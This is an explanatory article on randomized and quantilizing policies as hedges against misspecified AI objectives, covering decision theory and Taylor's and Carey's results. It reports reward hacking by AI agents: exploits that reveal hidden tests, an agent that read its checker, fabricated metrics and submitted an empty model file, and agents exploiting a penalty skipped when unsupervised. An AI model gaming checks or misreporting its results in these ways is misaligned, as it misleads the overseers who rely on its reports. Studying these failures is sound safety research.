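# Randomization and policy entropy as a hedge against misspecified objectives

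## What does it mean to randomize because the objective may be wrong?

Randomizing against a misspecified objective is a proposal from AI safety research for how an agent should choose when the score it uses to rate actions may be wrong. Usually, an agent takes the action that scores highest. Under the proposal, it instead draws at random from a set of acceptable actions. The score is a designer's attempt to express what they want as a number. If that number is too high for some action, a thorough search for high scores will tend to find it. The usual agent will then take that action every time, while an agent that draws at random will take it only some of the time.

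### The proxy and the true objective

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, including whatever the designer never wrote down. The *proxy objective* is the score or reward that the designer gives the agent instead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests for working code. Any difference between the proxy and the true objective is *misspecification*, and *reward hacking* means scoring high on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition in its experiments, counting any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. It also calls the true reward "hypothetical". The term fits because, outside a purpose-built experiment, nobody has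 the true objective in a form that a computer could evaluate, or they would have given it to the agent.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent on a suite of software tasks. On one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, and METR regards none of the three figures as robust. The highest estimate reflects the proxy, passing the tests,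 and is more than twenty times the lowest, which comes closer to reflecting the true objective, solving the task.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a smaller episode that shows the mechanics more clearly. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to build a machine-learning pipeline in five steps and report how well the resulting model performed. An automatic checker looked for three numbers in a report file and checked that a model file existed. The agent read the checker's code, worked out that the checker never opened the model file, made up three plausible numbers and attached an empty file. The submission passed every automatic check.

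Randomization is meant for the errors that remain after a designer repairs the proxy. Repair works up to a point. Thaman closed some of the shortcuts in the test environment and cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% without lowering the rate of honest success. But a designer can only close shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and Rogero judges that preventing every form of cheating is usually not feasible.

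### Policies, entropy and the softmax

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *stochastic policy* assigns a probability to each action in each situation, then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. A *deterministic policy* is the special case in which one action in each situation has probability 1.

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are. Its formula is

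H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the actions and the logarithm is the natural one, which makes the unit the nat. For a fair coin, H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = log 2, or about 0.693 nats. For a choice that goes 90/10, H = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.325 nats. A deterministic policy has entropy zero, and an even draw among n actions has the highest entropy possible, log n. The formula contains only probabilities. A policy that picks a good plan nine times in ten and a terrible one the tenth time has the same entropy as a policy with those odds reversed.

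Many of the proposals also compare the policy with a *base distribution*, written π0. This is a reference distribution over actions, such as those a competent person would take or those a language model took before its designers trained it on the reward. The *density ratio* of an action is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under π0. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of that ratio over actions drawn from the policy, and it is a common measure of how far a policy has moved from its base. If the base is a fair coin and the policy goes 90/10, the KL divergence is the base's entropy minus the policy's, or 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. This subtraction works because the base is uniform, in which case raising the policy's entropy is the same as keeping it close to the base.

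A *softmax policy* makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × score). The number β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how strongly the policy favours high scores. If two actions have scores 1 and 0, the policy picks each with equal probability at β = 0 and gives the 90/10 choice above at β = 2.2. As β grows without limit, the policy approaches a maximizer. Among all policies, the softmax policy maximizes expected score plus 1/β times entropy.

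Language models also generate text by sampling from a softmax. Thaman ran most of the models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at a temperature of 0.7, or β of about 1.4. But this softmax uses the network's own scores for the next fragment of text, not a designer's scores for whole plans, so an agent can vary its wording from run to run and still arrive at the same exploit.

### Three reasons to act at random

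Two of the common reasons for randomizing have nothing to do with a wrong objective.

A learner randomizes in order to explore. If it always repeats the best action it has found so far, it learns nothing about the others. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, give an example of the trouble this causes. They trained language models on small grid puzzles in which the agent sees one reward while the researchers keep a second, hidden score for what they want. In one puzzle, Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the researchers want it to complete laps. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single tile. Their observed reward settled at about 22 and their hidden reward near 0. The best attainable observed reward is around 50, so the models did poorly even on the reward they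 could see, and a wider search might have raised both rewards.

However, exploration is still guided by the proxy, so it will lead to an exploit as readily as to an honest solution. In another of the puzzles, a shortcut crosses a penalty square, but the observed reward omits the penalty whenever a supervisor is absent. Çağatan and Zhao prompted the model to consider unexplored regions and to question the obvious move. The prompted model explored more at first, but it then found the shortcut and settled on it, later than the unprompted model had.

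A player in a game randomizes to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins if the faces match. A player who favours heads will lose to an opponent who notices, but one who chooses heads and tails with equal probability has no bias to exploit. Both players know exactly what the correct payoffs are.

An agent that randomizes as a hedge may have no opponent and may know the exact score of every available plan. It does not know where the score departs from the true objective, and more experience of the score will not teach it that. A learner that explores can randomize less as its estimates improve, and designers often have it stop exploring altogether once they put it to use. A hedge that stopped then would be missing when the agent began to act on the world.

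### Ten plans

Suppose an agent has ten plans that all pass a threshold of 8 on the proxy. Nine of them score 9 and are truly worth 9. The tenth scores 10 because it exploits an error in the proxy, and is worth −100.

A maximizer takes the tenth plan and gets −100. An agent that draws evenly among the ten gets, on average,

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.9.

That is still a loss, but a far smaller one, and nine times in ten the agent actually ends up with 9. Now let the flawed plan be worth minus a million. The same draw averages 8.1 − 100,000, or about −100,000. Softmax policies fall in between:

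| Policy | Chance of taking the flawed plan | Average if that plan is worth −100 | Average if it is worth −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 10% | −1.9 | about −100,000 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 23% | −16.3 | about −232,000 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 94% | −93.8 | about −943,000 |
| Maximizer | 100% | −100 | −1,000,000 |

The even draw makes the disaster ten times less likely but no less severe. The nine good plans are worth 81 in total, so the draw is better on average than doing nothing (worth 0) only if the flawed plan is worth more than −81.

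The example also assumes that the top-scored plan is the flawed one, and much depends on that. Suppose instead that one of the ten plans is flawed but comes top only with probability r. The maximizer then averages 9 − 109r, while the even draw still averages −1.9. Whatever the size of the loss, the two are equal at r = 0.1, which is the value r would have if the ranking carried no information about which plan was flawed. Random choice therefore beats maximizing exactly when the top-scored plan is more likely than the others to be flawed. This is reasonable to fear, because errors that inflate a score push plans up the ranking, but it is still an assumption about the errors. If the score is a good guide and flawed plans mostly rank lower, the maximizer averages close to 9 and randomizing only lowers the average.

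*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates the appeal of randomizing with a large heap of apples. If only one is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe. The argument depends on the size of the heap. If one plan in a thousand is flawed and worth −100, and the rest average 9, choosing uniformly at random yields about 8.9 on average, almost as good as having no flawed plan. If the flawed plan is worth minus a million, there would have to be about 111,000 plans before the average rose above zero.

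If the plans come from an existing language model, the rate at which it cheats in ordinary use gives a rough idea of what share of them are bad. Thaman tested 13 models and found exploits in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) of runs. As of early December 2026, the four newest model reports in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, showed cheating in 0.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) to 18.6% (Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen) of runs. The rate also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's submission. These rates average over many tasks, so none of them is the share of bad plans on a particular task, but one in ten looks fair rather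 than pessimistic for the example. Keeping only the plans that pass a threshold may well raise the share of bad ones, since a successful cheat passes.

### Forms of the proposal

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses agents that optimize "less strongly" for their target, an idea it traces to the intuition that reward hacking takes more optimization pressure to discover than the desired behaviour does. The evidence for that intuition is mixed. In its favour, Thaman compared two models built on the same base and found that the one DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited the tests in 13.9% of runs, against 0.6% for the other, although the rest of their later training also differed. Çağatan and Zhao likewise saw no gap between observed and hidden reward in their models until they trained them on the observed reward. Against it, the Boat Race models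 found the exploit at once and never tried a full lap, so weaker optimization will not necessarily avoid an exploit that is easy to find.

The proposals restrain the agent in different ways. A *quantilizer* samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a closed form in which every action above the cut-off has its base probability divided by q. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* adds an entropy bonus to the reward, so a policy loses some reward whenever it becomes more predictable. A *KL penalty* keeps the policy near a trusted one by subtracting an amount proportional to their KL divergence from the reward. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives the planner an *aspiration*, a value or range that its expected total should reach,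 and the planner samples from actions that are good enough to reach it.

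## When can a random choice beat the best single choice?

All of these proposals have the agent give up some of its chance of taking the top-scored action. Standard decision theory offers nothing in return for that. Suppose an agent knows the value V(a) of each action a, and takes action a with probability p(a). The expected value of this lottery is

Σ p(a) V(a),

which is a weighted average of the values of the single actions. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the best single action is at least as good as any lottery. The two tie only if the lottery puts all its probability on actions that share first place.

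If an agent is uncertain about the objective but has probabilities for it, a random choice still cannot beat the best single action on average. Suppose objective 1 is right with probability w and objective 2 with probability 1 − w. Each action a then has an average value of w V₁(a) + (1 − w) V₂(a), and the value of a random choice is a weighted mean of these averages, so it cannot exceed the largest one. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves the general version. Icard's *Why Be Random?* gives the example of a driver who would like to run a stop sign at an empty intersection but fears that a patrol officer may be watching. On the usual Bayesian view, the driver may flip a coin only if stopping and going seem equally good.

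The even draw over the previous section's ten plans beat the maximizer, averaging −1.9 against −100, because the maximizer chose by the proxy. A single plan chosen by its expected true value can still beat the draw. Suppose the designer believes that exactly one plan is flawed, that it is the top-scored plan with probability 0.5, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be any of the other nine. The top plan then averages 9 − 109 × 0.5 = −45.5. Each of the other nine is flawed with probability 1/18 and averages about 2.9, compared with −1.9 for the even draw. A designer with good reason to distrust the top plan would do better to rule it out than to draw from all ten.

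### When nobody can supply the probabilities

The argument for randomizing begins where the designer has no probabilities to offer. Take two actions and two candidate objectives:

| Choice | Payoff under objective 1 | Payoff under objective 2 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Action B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 on average |

An agent that takes A with probability p and B otherwise expects 10p under objective 1 and 10(1 − p) under objective 2. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/2. Choosing by a fair coin flip therefore guarantees an expected value of 5 whichever objective is correct, while always taking the same action guarantees only 0.

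The guarantee can lower the average score, by an amount that depends on how likely the designer thinks each objective is. If the two objectives are equally likely, A, B and every lottery between them average 5, so flipping the coin loses nothing. If objective 1 has probability 0.8, A averages 8, which is 3 more than the coin. A worst-case rule does not use the 0.8, even if the designer has good evidence for it.

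Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who is *ambiguity-averse*, meaning that she judges a choice by the worst of the probability distributions she considers possible. For any such attitude to risk that meets a mild continuity condition, they can construct a problem in which choosing at random beats every fixed choice. In the 2016 working-paper version, the problem uses an urn of balls in K colours and unknown proportions. The player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 if they do not. Every ball might have the named colour, so the worst case for any fixed colour is a certain loss of $1. A player who picks the colour with a fair K-sided die loses with probability 1/K whatever the urn contains. With ten colours, the die guarantees an expected gain of 80 cents.

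The ten plans have the same structure if nobody has any idea which one is flawed. Each plan alone guarantees only −100, while the even draw guarantees an average of −1.9. Refusing all ten is better still, because it guarantees 0. The theorem shows that such problems exist for every ambiguity-averse decision-maker, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### The coin has to land last

The coin flip protects the agent only if the objective is fixed before the opponent sees the result. An opponent who sees the coin come up A can choose objective 2, which returns the guarantee to 0. The opponent may know the odds in advance, as long as the result stays hidden.

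Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, credit the hedging argument to Howard Raiffa in 1961 and show that it depends on the order in which the uncertainties are resolved. Suppose a player can bet on red or black, for $10 or nothing, with an urn of unknown mix, and flips a coin to choose between the two bets. If the colour of the ball is settled first, the coin gives the player an even chance of $10 whatever the colour is. If the coin is settled first, the player ends up with a bet on red or a bet on black, each with unknown odds, so the mixed bet is just as ambiguous as either bet alone. They consider both orders equally plausible in general and leave the choice to the application.

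When an objective is misspecified, the order of events usually favours randomization, because what the designer wants and where the score departs from it are normally fixed before the agent draws a plan. The order would reverse if, say, an attacker could alter the score after seeing which plan the agent had picked.

Even in the favourable order, the agent may not want to go through with the result. Once the coin has landed on A, the agent holds an action that guarantees 0, and by the same reasoning as before it should toss again. Delage and colleagues find a similar problem in an example where all the probabilities are known. A manager chooses among five projects and rates each by its average squared shortfall below its own mean, minus that mean, so lower is better. This rating is not an expected value, so the averaging argument does not apply. The best single project, number 3, rates 0.050,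 while a lottery with a 63% chance of project 1 and a 37% chance of project 5 rates −0.054. But projects 1 and 5 each rate 0.150 on their own, so once the lottery has picked one, the manager would rather switch to number 3. Delage and colleagues suggest that she have a third party carry out the result, sign a contract with penalties, or announce the strategy publicly. The designer of a software agent has a simpler option, which is to put the draw in code that the agent's planner cannot rerun, though this depends on the agent not finding a way around it.

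### Lotteries and splitting

The coin guarantees a payoff of 5 only on average, and any single toss still pays 0 or 10. If the agent can divide its effort, and payoff is proportional to effort, then putting half into each action pays 5 for certain under either objective. Anyone who dislikes risk will prefer that. Similarly, Delage and colleagues prove that a lottery adds nothing if the decision-maker can already blend the options in any proportion and her measure of risk never penalizes blending. Randomizing is therefore a substitute for splitting, useful when the options are indivisible, as in a choice between building two bridges, where half of each would carry no traffic.

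Economists have studied the divisible case as a problem of public policy. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, considers a planner who must treat many people without knowing which treatment is better, and argues for giving different treatments to people with the same observed characteristics. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) reviews earlier results of Manski's in which this mixed assignment is optimal by a worst-case criterion even when the planner knows everything the data could reveal. One objection is that people may want the planner to treat like cases alike, which Manski (2025) discusses in a later chapter also titled *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*.

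An agent that makes many small choices can come close to splitting by tossing a separate coin for each. Suppose it has 100 tasks, and each adds 0.1 to the total if the action suits the objective. The total still averages 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a single toss decided everything, as it would for an agent with only one large decision, the standard deviation would be 5.

### Minimax and maximum entropy

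The mathematics behind the coin toss is John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which covers two-player games with finitely many options where one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players can randomize, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit them. In the two-action game without randomization, the agent can guarantee only 0, while an opponent who must choose an objective first can't keep the agent below 10. If both can toss coins, both figures become an expected payoff of 5.

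Grünwald and Dawid prove a variant in which the opponent, called Nature, picks a probability distribution over states of the world from a permitted set. They define a distribution's *generalized entropy* as the lowest expected loss an agent could achieve if it knew the distribution. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, losses are bounded, and the set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members). Then some act, possibly random, has the smallest worst-case expected loss, and it is also a best reply to the distribution in the set with the highest generalized entropy.

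Ordinary entropy is the relevant measure when a forecaster is scored by logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happens. A 50/50 forecast for a coin toss has a loss of 0.693 whichever side comes up. A 90/10 forecast has a loss of 0.105 if the favoured side comes up and 2.303 if it does not. If the forecaster knows nothing about the coin, the forecast with the highest entropy, 50/50, has the smallest worst-case loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under very general conditions, a forecaster with partial knowledge also minimizes worst-case loss by choosing the highest-entropy forecast consistent with that knowledge.

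The entropy in this result is that of Nature's distribution. The forecaster states 50/50 every time without randomizing, so the result does not prove that high-entropy policies are robust. Grünwald and Dawid also analyze a guessing problem with the same structure as the two-action game. The hardest distribution to face is again 50/50, and every lottery over guesses is a best reply to it, but only a fair coin flip is robust. Finding the maximum-entropy distribution is therefore, in their words, "of no help whatsoever" in finding the robust strategy.

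The most robust lottery is not always an even one. If B's payoff under objective 2 drops from 10 to 2, a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of only 1. Choosing A with probability 1/6 guarantees about 1.67, because the expected payoff is then the same under both objectives (10 × 1/6 = 2 × 5/6). This better policy has lower entropy than the coin, 0.45 nats against 0.69. An entropy bonus does protect against a particular family of altered rewards, but showing this takes a separate derivation. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether worst-case reasoning is wise, and they warn that all minimax methods have problems.

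### Minimizing regret

The altered game shows one of those problems. The lottery mostly picks B, the action with little to gain, because the worst-case rule gives most weight to the objective under which everything pays badly. *Minimax regret*, a criterion that Leonard Savage suggested without endorsing, instead compares each payoff with the best possible under the same objective. Taking A with probability p gives an expected regret of 10(1 − p) under objective 1 and 2p under objective 2. The larger of these is minimized at p = 5/6, where both are about 1.67. Minimax regret therefore takes A five sixths of the time, while the other worst-case criterion takes it only a sixth of the time. Randomizing also reduces the maximum regret only slightly here, since always taking A has a maximum regret of 2.

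In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) apply minimax regret to an agent that acts over many steps and knows only bounds on its reward function. They define the regret of a policy π under a reward r as the value of the best policy for r minus the value of π. They then look for the policy that minimizes the largest regret over all rewards within the bounds. If its largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any permitted reward.

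Their algorithm finds the best policy against a short list of rewards, searches for the reward and rival policy that give this policy the most regret, adds them to the list, and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The agent's policy may randomize, but the rival's need not, because it responds to a single known reward and so the averaging argument applies. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to worst-case payoff because optimizing for worst-case payoff makes an agent too conservative. In an extreme case, if the bounds allow a reward under which every policy earns zero and none under which any policy earns less, every policy has a worst-case payoff of zero and the criterion cannot rank them. Regret is unaffected, because every policy has zero regret under that reward.

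They also treat the hedge as a stopgap, used mainly to choose questions for the user of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" Each answer narrows the bounds, and in their experiments this produced near-optimal policies from a very imprecise reward. A designer who can ask such questions is better off doing so than relying on randomization. But both the questions and the guarantee depend on the true reward lying within the bounds. If the designer's description of a state omits something that matters, bounds on that state's reward can't make up for the omission.

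### Does a wrong objective behave like an adversary?

Worst-case reasoning is natural against an opponent, and although the errors in a misspecified objective do not shift in response to the agent's policy, the agent's own search can produce a similar effect. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high. In the paper's simplest example, also given in the explainer *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that much. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised some of the simulated figures and confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move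 further apart.

Disappointment does not mean that the choice was bad. In the illustration every other choice would also have been worth 0. To see whether randomizing would help, suppose that an agent has 1,000 plans, and that

score = true value + error,

where the true value and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Since true value and error vary equally, a plan with score s has an expected true value of s/2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the best score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6, and the plan behind it is worth about 2.3.

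| How the agent chooses | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scored plan | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Random draw from the top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Random draw from all 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Randomizing reduces the disappointment. The top-scored plan falls short of its score by 2.3 on average, and a draw from the top tenth by only 1.2. But the true value falls by the same amount, because half of every extra point of score is real and half is error. The top plan is still better when errors are larger. If the errors have three times the spread of the true values, the top plan is worth about 1.0 and a draw from the top tenth about 0.55. With normal errors of equal spread, randomizing therefore lowers the expected true value.

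Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, they would rank options by their expected true value given the estimate, which pulls unreliable estimates further towards the average. Suppose true values are standard normal as before, one plan scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1, and another scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 3. Their expected true values are 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/10 = 0.4, so the agent should always take the plan with the lower score. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, its author and colleagues published a paper a year after Smith and Winkler's that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method uses the data on all the options to help determine how far to correct each one.

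A random draw from the high-scoring plans can beat the top-scored plan only if expected true value falls somewhere as the score rises. Independent normal errors never cause such a fall, but heavy-tailed errors can, and exploits do so directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's empty model file passed every automatic check, so some submissions with perfect scores were worthless, and a stricter search for perfect scores could well have raised their share. If the designer knew the score at which true value starts to fall, the best policy would still be a single choice, the plan that scores just below that point. A random draw helps a designer who suspects a fall but cannot locate it. That designer cannot compute the Bayesian correction either, because it requires a distribution for errors that nobody has identified. The draw can still offer a worst-case guarantee, but this requires some limit on the harm the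 unknown errors can do, since a draw guarantees very little if any plan might be worth minus a million.

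## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and has it worked in tests?

A quantilizer gets its limit on harm from the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour rarely does serious harm, an agent that stays statistically close to ordinary behaviour cannot do serious harm very often either, whatever the designer left out of the score. Jessica Taylor introduced the method in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where Taylor was a research fellow.)

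### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer gives the agent a base distribution π0 over actions, a proxy score for each action, and a fraction q. The base distribution might, for example, weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The agent ranks the actions by score and goes down the list from the top until the actions it has covered have a total base probability of q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action would take the total past q, the agent counts only enough of that action's probability to reach q.

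Suppose q = 0.1 and there are four actions:

| Action | Proxy score | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| D | 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

A and B make up 0.07 of the 0.1, and C makes up the remaining 0.03. Dividing each share by 0.1 gives the quantilizer's probabilities. The average score rises from 4.4 under the base distribution to 7.8 under the quantilizer. The quantilizer takes B more often than A because people do, even though A scores higher.

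At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximizer over the actions that have nonzero base probability. In this example, it always takes A once q falls to 0.02.

### The bound on expected cost

None of the density ratios in the table exceeds 10, and with q = 0.1 none ever could. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. By construction,

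Q(a) ≤ π0(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over the actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. Suppose the cost is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, and the base distribution has an accident rate of 1%. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's accident rate is at most 10%, and it gets that high only if every accident comes from an action in the top tenth. At q = 0.01, the bound is 100%, so it gives no protection.

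The proof does not use the proxy score, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is. It also holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designer does not have to list what could go wrong. The designer does need good evidence that the base distribution has a low average cost.

MIRI applies this reasoning to the standard worry that an agent that settles for "good enough" might build a maximizer to do its job, since maximizing is an effective way to pass any threshold. People rarely build maximizers to do their work. If they did so in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so in at most one out of 100,000. This bound covers only a single decision, and the factors of 1/q can multiply over a series of decisions.

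### In what sense a quantilizer is optimal

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any policy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every non-negative cost function.

The proof considers a possible cost function that assigns 1 to a single action and 0 to every other. For that function, the designer's condition caps the action's probability at its base probability divided by q. Any action might be the costly one, so every action has such a cap. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under these caps because it gives the top-scored action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

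The theorem's safety condition must hold for every non-negative cost function. A designer who knew that deleting files was the only serious danger would not need such a broad condition, and could cap the actions that delete files and let the agent maximize over the rest. Because costs cannot be negative, the theorem also assumes that the proxy score never misses a benefit. Finally, the policy with the highest proxy score under the safety condition may not have the highest true value.

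The theorem leaves q open, but a designer who can estimate the base distribution's hidden cost can work out a good value. Suppose the proxy never understates an action's value and overstates it by at most k on average over the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least the average score of its top fraction minus k/q. If scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the top fraction q averages 10 − 5q, so the guarantee is

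10 − 5q − k/q.

With k = 0.1, imitation (q = 1) guarantees 4.9. The guarantee peaks at about 8.6 when q is 0.14, and falls just below zero at q = 0.01. The q that gives the best guarantee rises with k, and once k reaches 5 the best choice is imitation.

### When the score can also be too low

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens when the score can miss benefits as well as harms. In this version,

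true reward = stated reward + unstated reward.

The stated reward is the proxy, and the unstated reward is everything the designer left out, good or bad. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations. Carey assumes that their expected unstated reward is at least −k, because a teacher who forgets to mention a rule should still follow it when demonstrating the task. Carey then looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed true reward over all the unstated rewards that meet this condition. Which strategy is best depends on how good or bad the unstated reward of any one action can be.

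If it can never exceed some number c, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Taylor's bound carries over, because c minus the unstated reward is never negative and can serve as the cost. This cost averages at most c + k over the demonstrations and so at most (c + k)/q under the quantilizer, which puts the quantilizer's expected unstated reward at

c − (c + k)/q

or higher. With k = 0.1, q = 0.1 and c = 0, the floor is −1. If actions can have unstated benefits of up to 1, it drops to −10. The demonstrations may then owe their decent average to hidden benefits that make up for hidden harms, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and drop the benefits. MIRI acknowledges this weakness when it notes that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

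If the unstated reward can never fall below −c but has no upper limit, the best strategy is either pure optimization or pure imitation. The optimizer is sure of the top score minus c, and the imitator of the demonstrators' average score minus k. A quantilizer can also lose the full c, because every action in its top fraction might carry that loss while hidden gains elsewhere hold up the demonstrators' average. It therefore risks as much as the optimizer for a lower score. (As printed, Carey's theorem limits every strategy to the lower of the two guarantees, which contradicts the theorem before it. The proof supports a limit at the higher one, and that is enough for the conclusion.)

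If hidden gains and losses can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the demonstrators guarantees a minimum outcome. Suppose the demonstrators take two actions equally often, and one secretly loses a million while the other secretly gains a million. The demonstrators break even, but a strategy that takes the losing action slightly more often than they do will lose heavily, and this loss has no limit because the million could be any number.

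The even spread of scores from 0 to 10 makes the comparison concrete. With k = 0.1, the guaranteed true rewards are:

| Limit on an action's unstated reward | Optimizer | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | none | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Never below −2 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Never below −8 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| No limit | none | none | 4.9 |

The first row fits a narrow task in which the score covers the benefits and any unexpected effects are harmful. It fits less well when an agent's actions have far-reaching effects, because some ordinary human actions probably do a lot of good that the score leaves out.

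### Why a single choice has no floor

The optimizer's lack of a guarantee, shown in the first row, is the strongest formal case for acting at random. With a finite list of actions, a fixed choice does have a limit on its loss. If demonstrators take an action with probability 0.001 and their hidden losses average at most 0.1, the loss from that action is at most 0.1/0.001 = 100. But as the designer divides the actions more finely, each one becomes rarer and the limit rises.

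Now suppose the action is a point on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, and a narrow band of angles carries a hidden loss L. If demonstrators steer into the band with probability ε, their average loss is εL. This average is 0.1 when the loss is 100 and the probability is 0.001, and also when the loss is 100,000 and the probability is one in a million. An agent that always picks the same angle loses L every time if that angle is in the band. L can grow without limit as the band narrows, even if the demonstrators' average loss stays at 0.1, so the agent's possible loss has no upper bound. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 enters the band with probability at most 10ε, so its expected loss is at most 10εL = 1, however narrow the band is.

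Carey points out that this also rules out agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy and closeness to the demonstrations. Such an agent may choose a very human-like action, but it still puts all its probability on one point. To have a floor, an agent must spread its choices nearly as widely as the demonstrators do. The reasoning is similar to that behind the coin toss between two candidate objectives, except that the designer doesn't have to list the candidates and needs only an average over the demonstrations and an upper limit on the unstated reward.

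The argument allows hidden losses to be arbitrarily narrow spikes, which is not always realistic. If the loss can change only gradually from one action to the next, a tall spike must have a wide base, so demonstrators would run into it too. In the example with evenly spread scores, if the actions are placed on a scale from 0 to 1 in order of score, and the loss changes by at most 10 per unit, then with k = 0.1 the loss at the top of the scale cannot exceed √(2 × 10 × 0.1), or about 1.4. The top-scored action is then guaranteed about 8.6, as much as the best quantilizer guarantees without the assumption. The loss probably does change gradually with steering angles, but often not with computer commands, where one wrong character can delete a whole disk instead of a temporary folder.

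### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three standard simulated tasks, each with a proxy that differs from the true reward:

| Task | Proxy | True reward | Demonstrations | What the proxy optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step, so a quick finish is best | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper (a simulated walker) | Average forward lean | Time survived plus distance covered | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
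| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The optimizers were standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. To make the quantilizers, Carey ranked whole episodes of human play by the proxy, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to predict the player's next move. The imitator was the same kind of network trained on all the episodes. The results cover values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01, although the description of the methods includes no value below 0.125.

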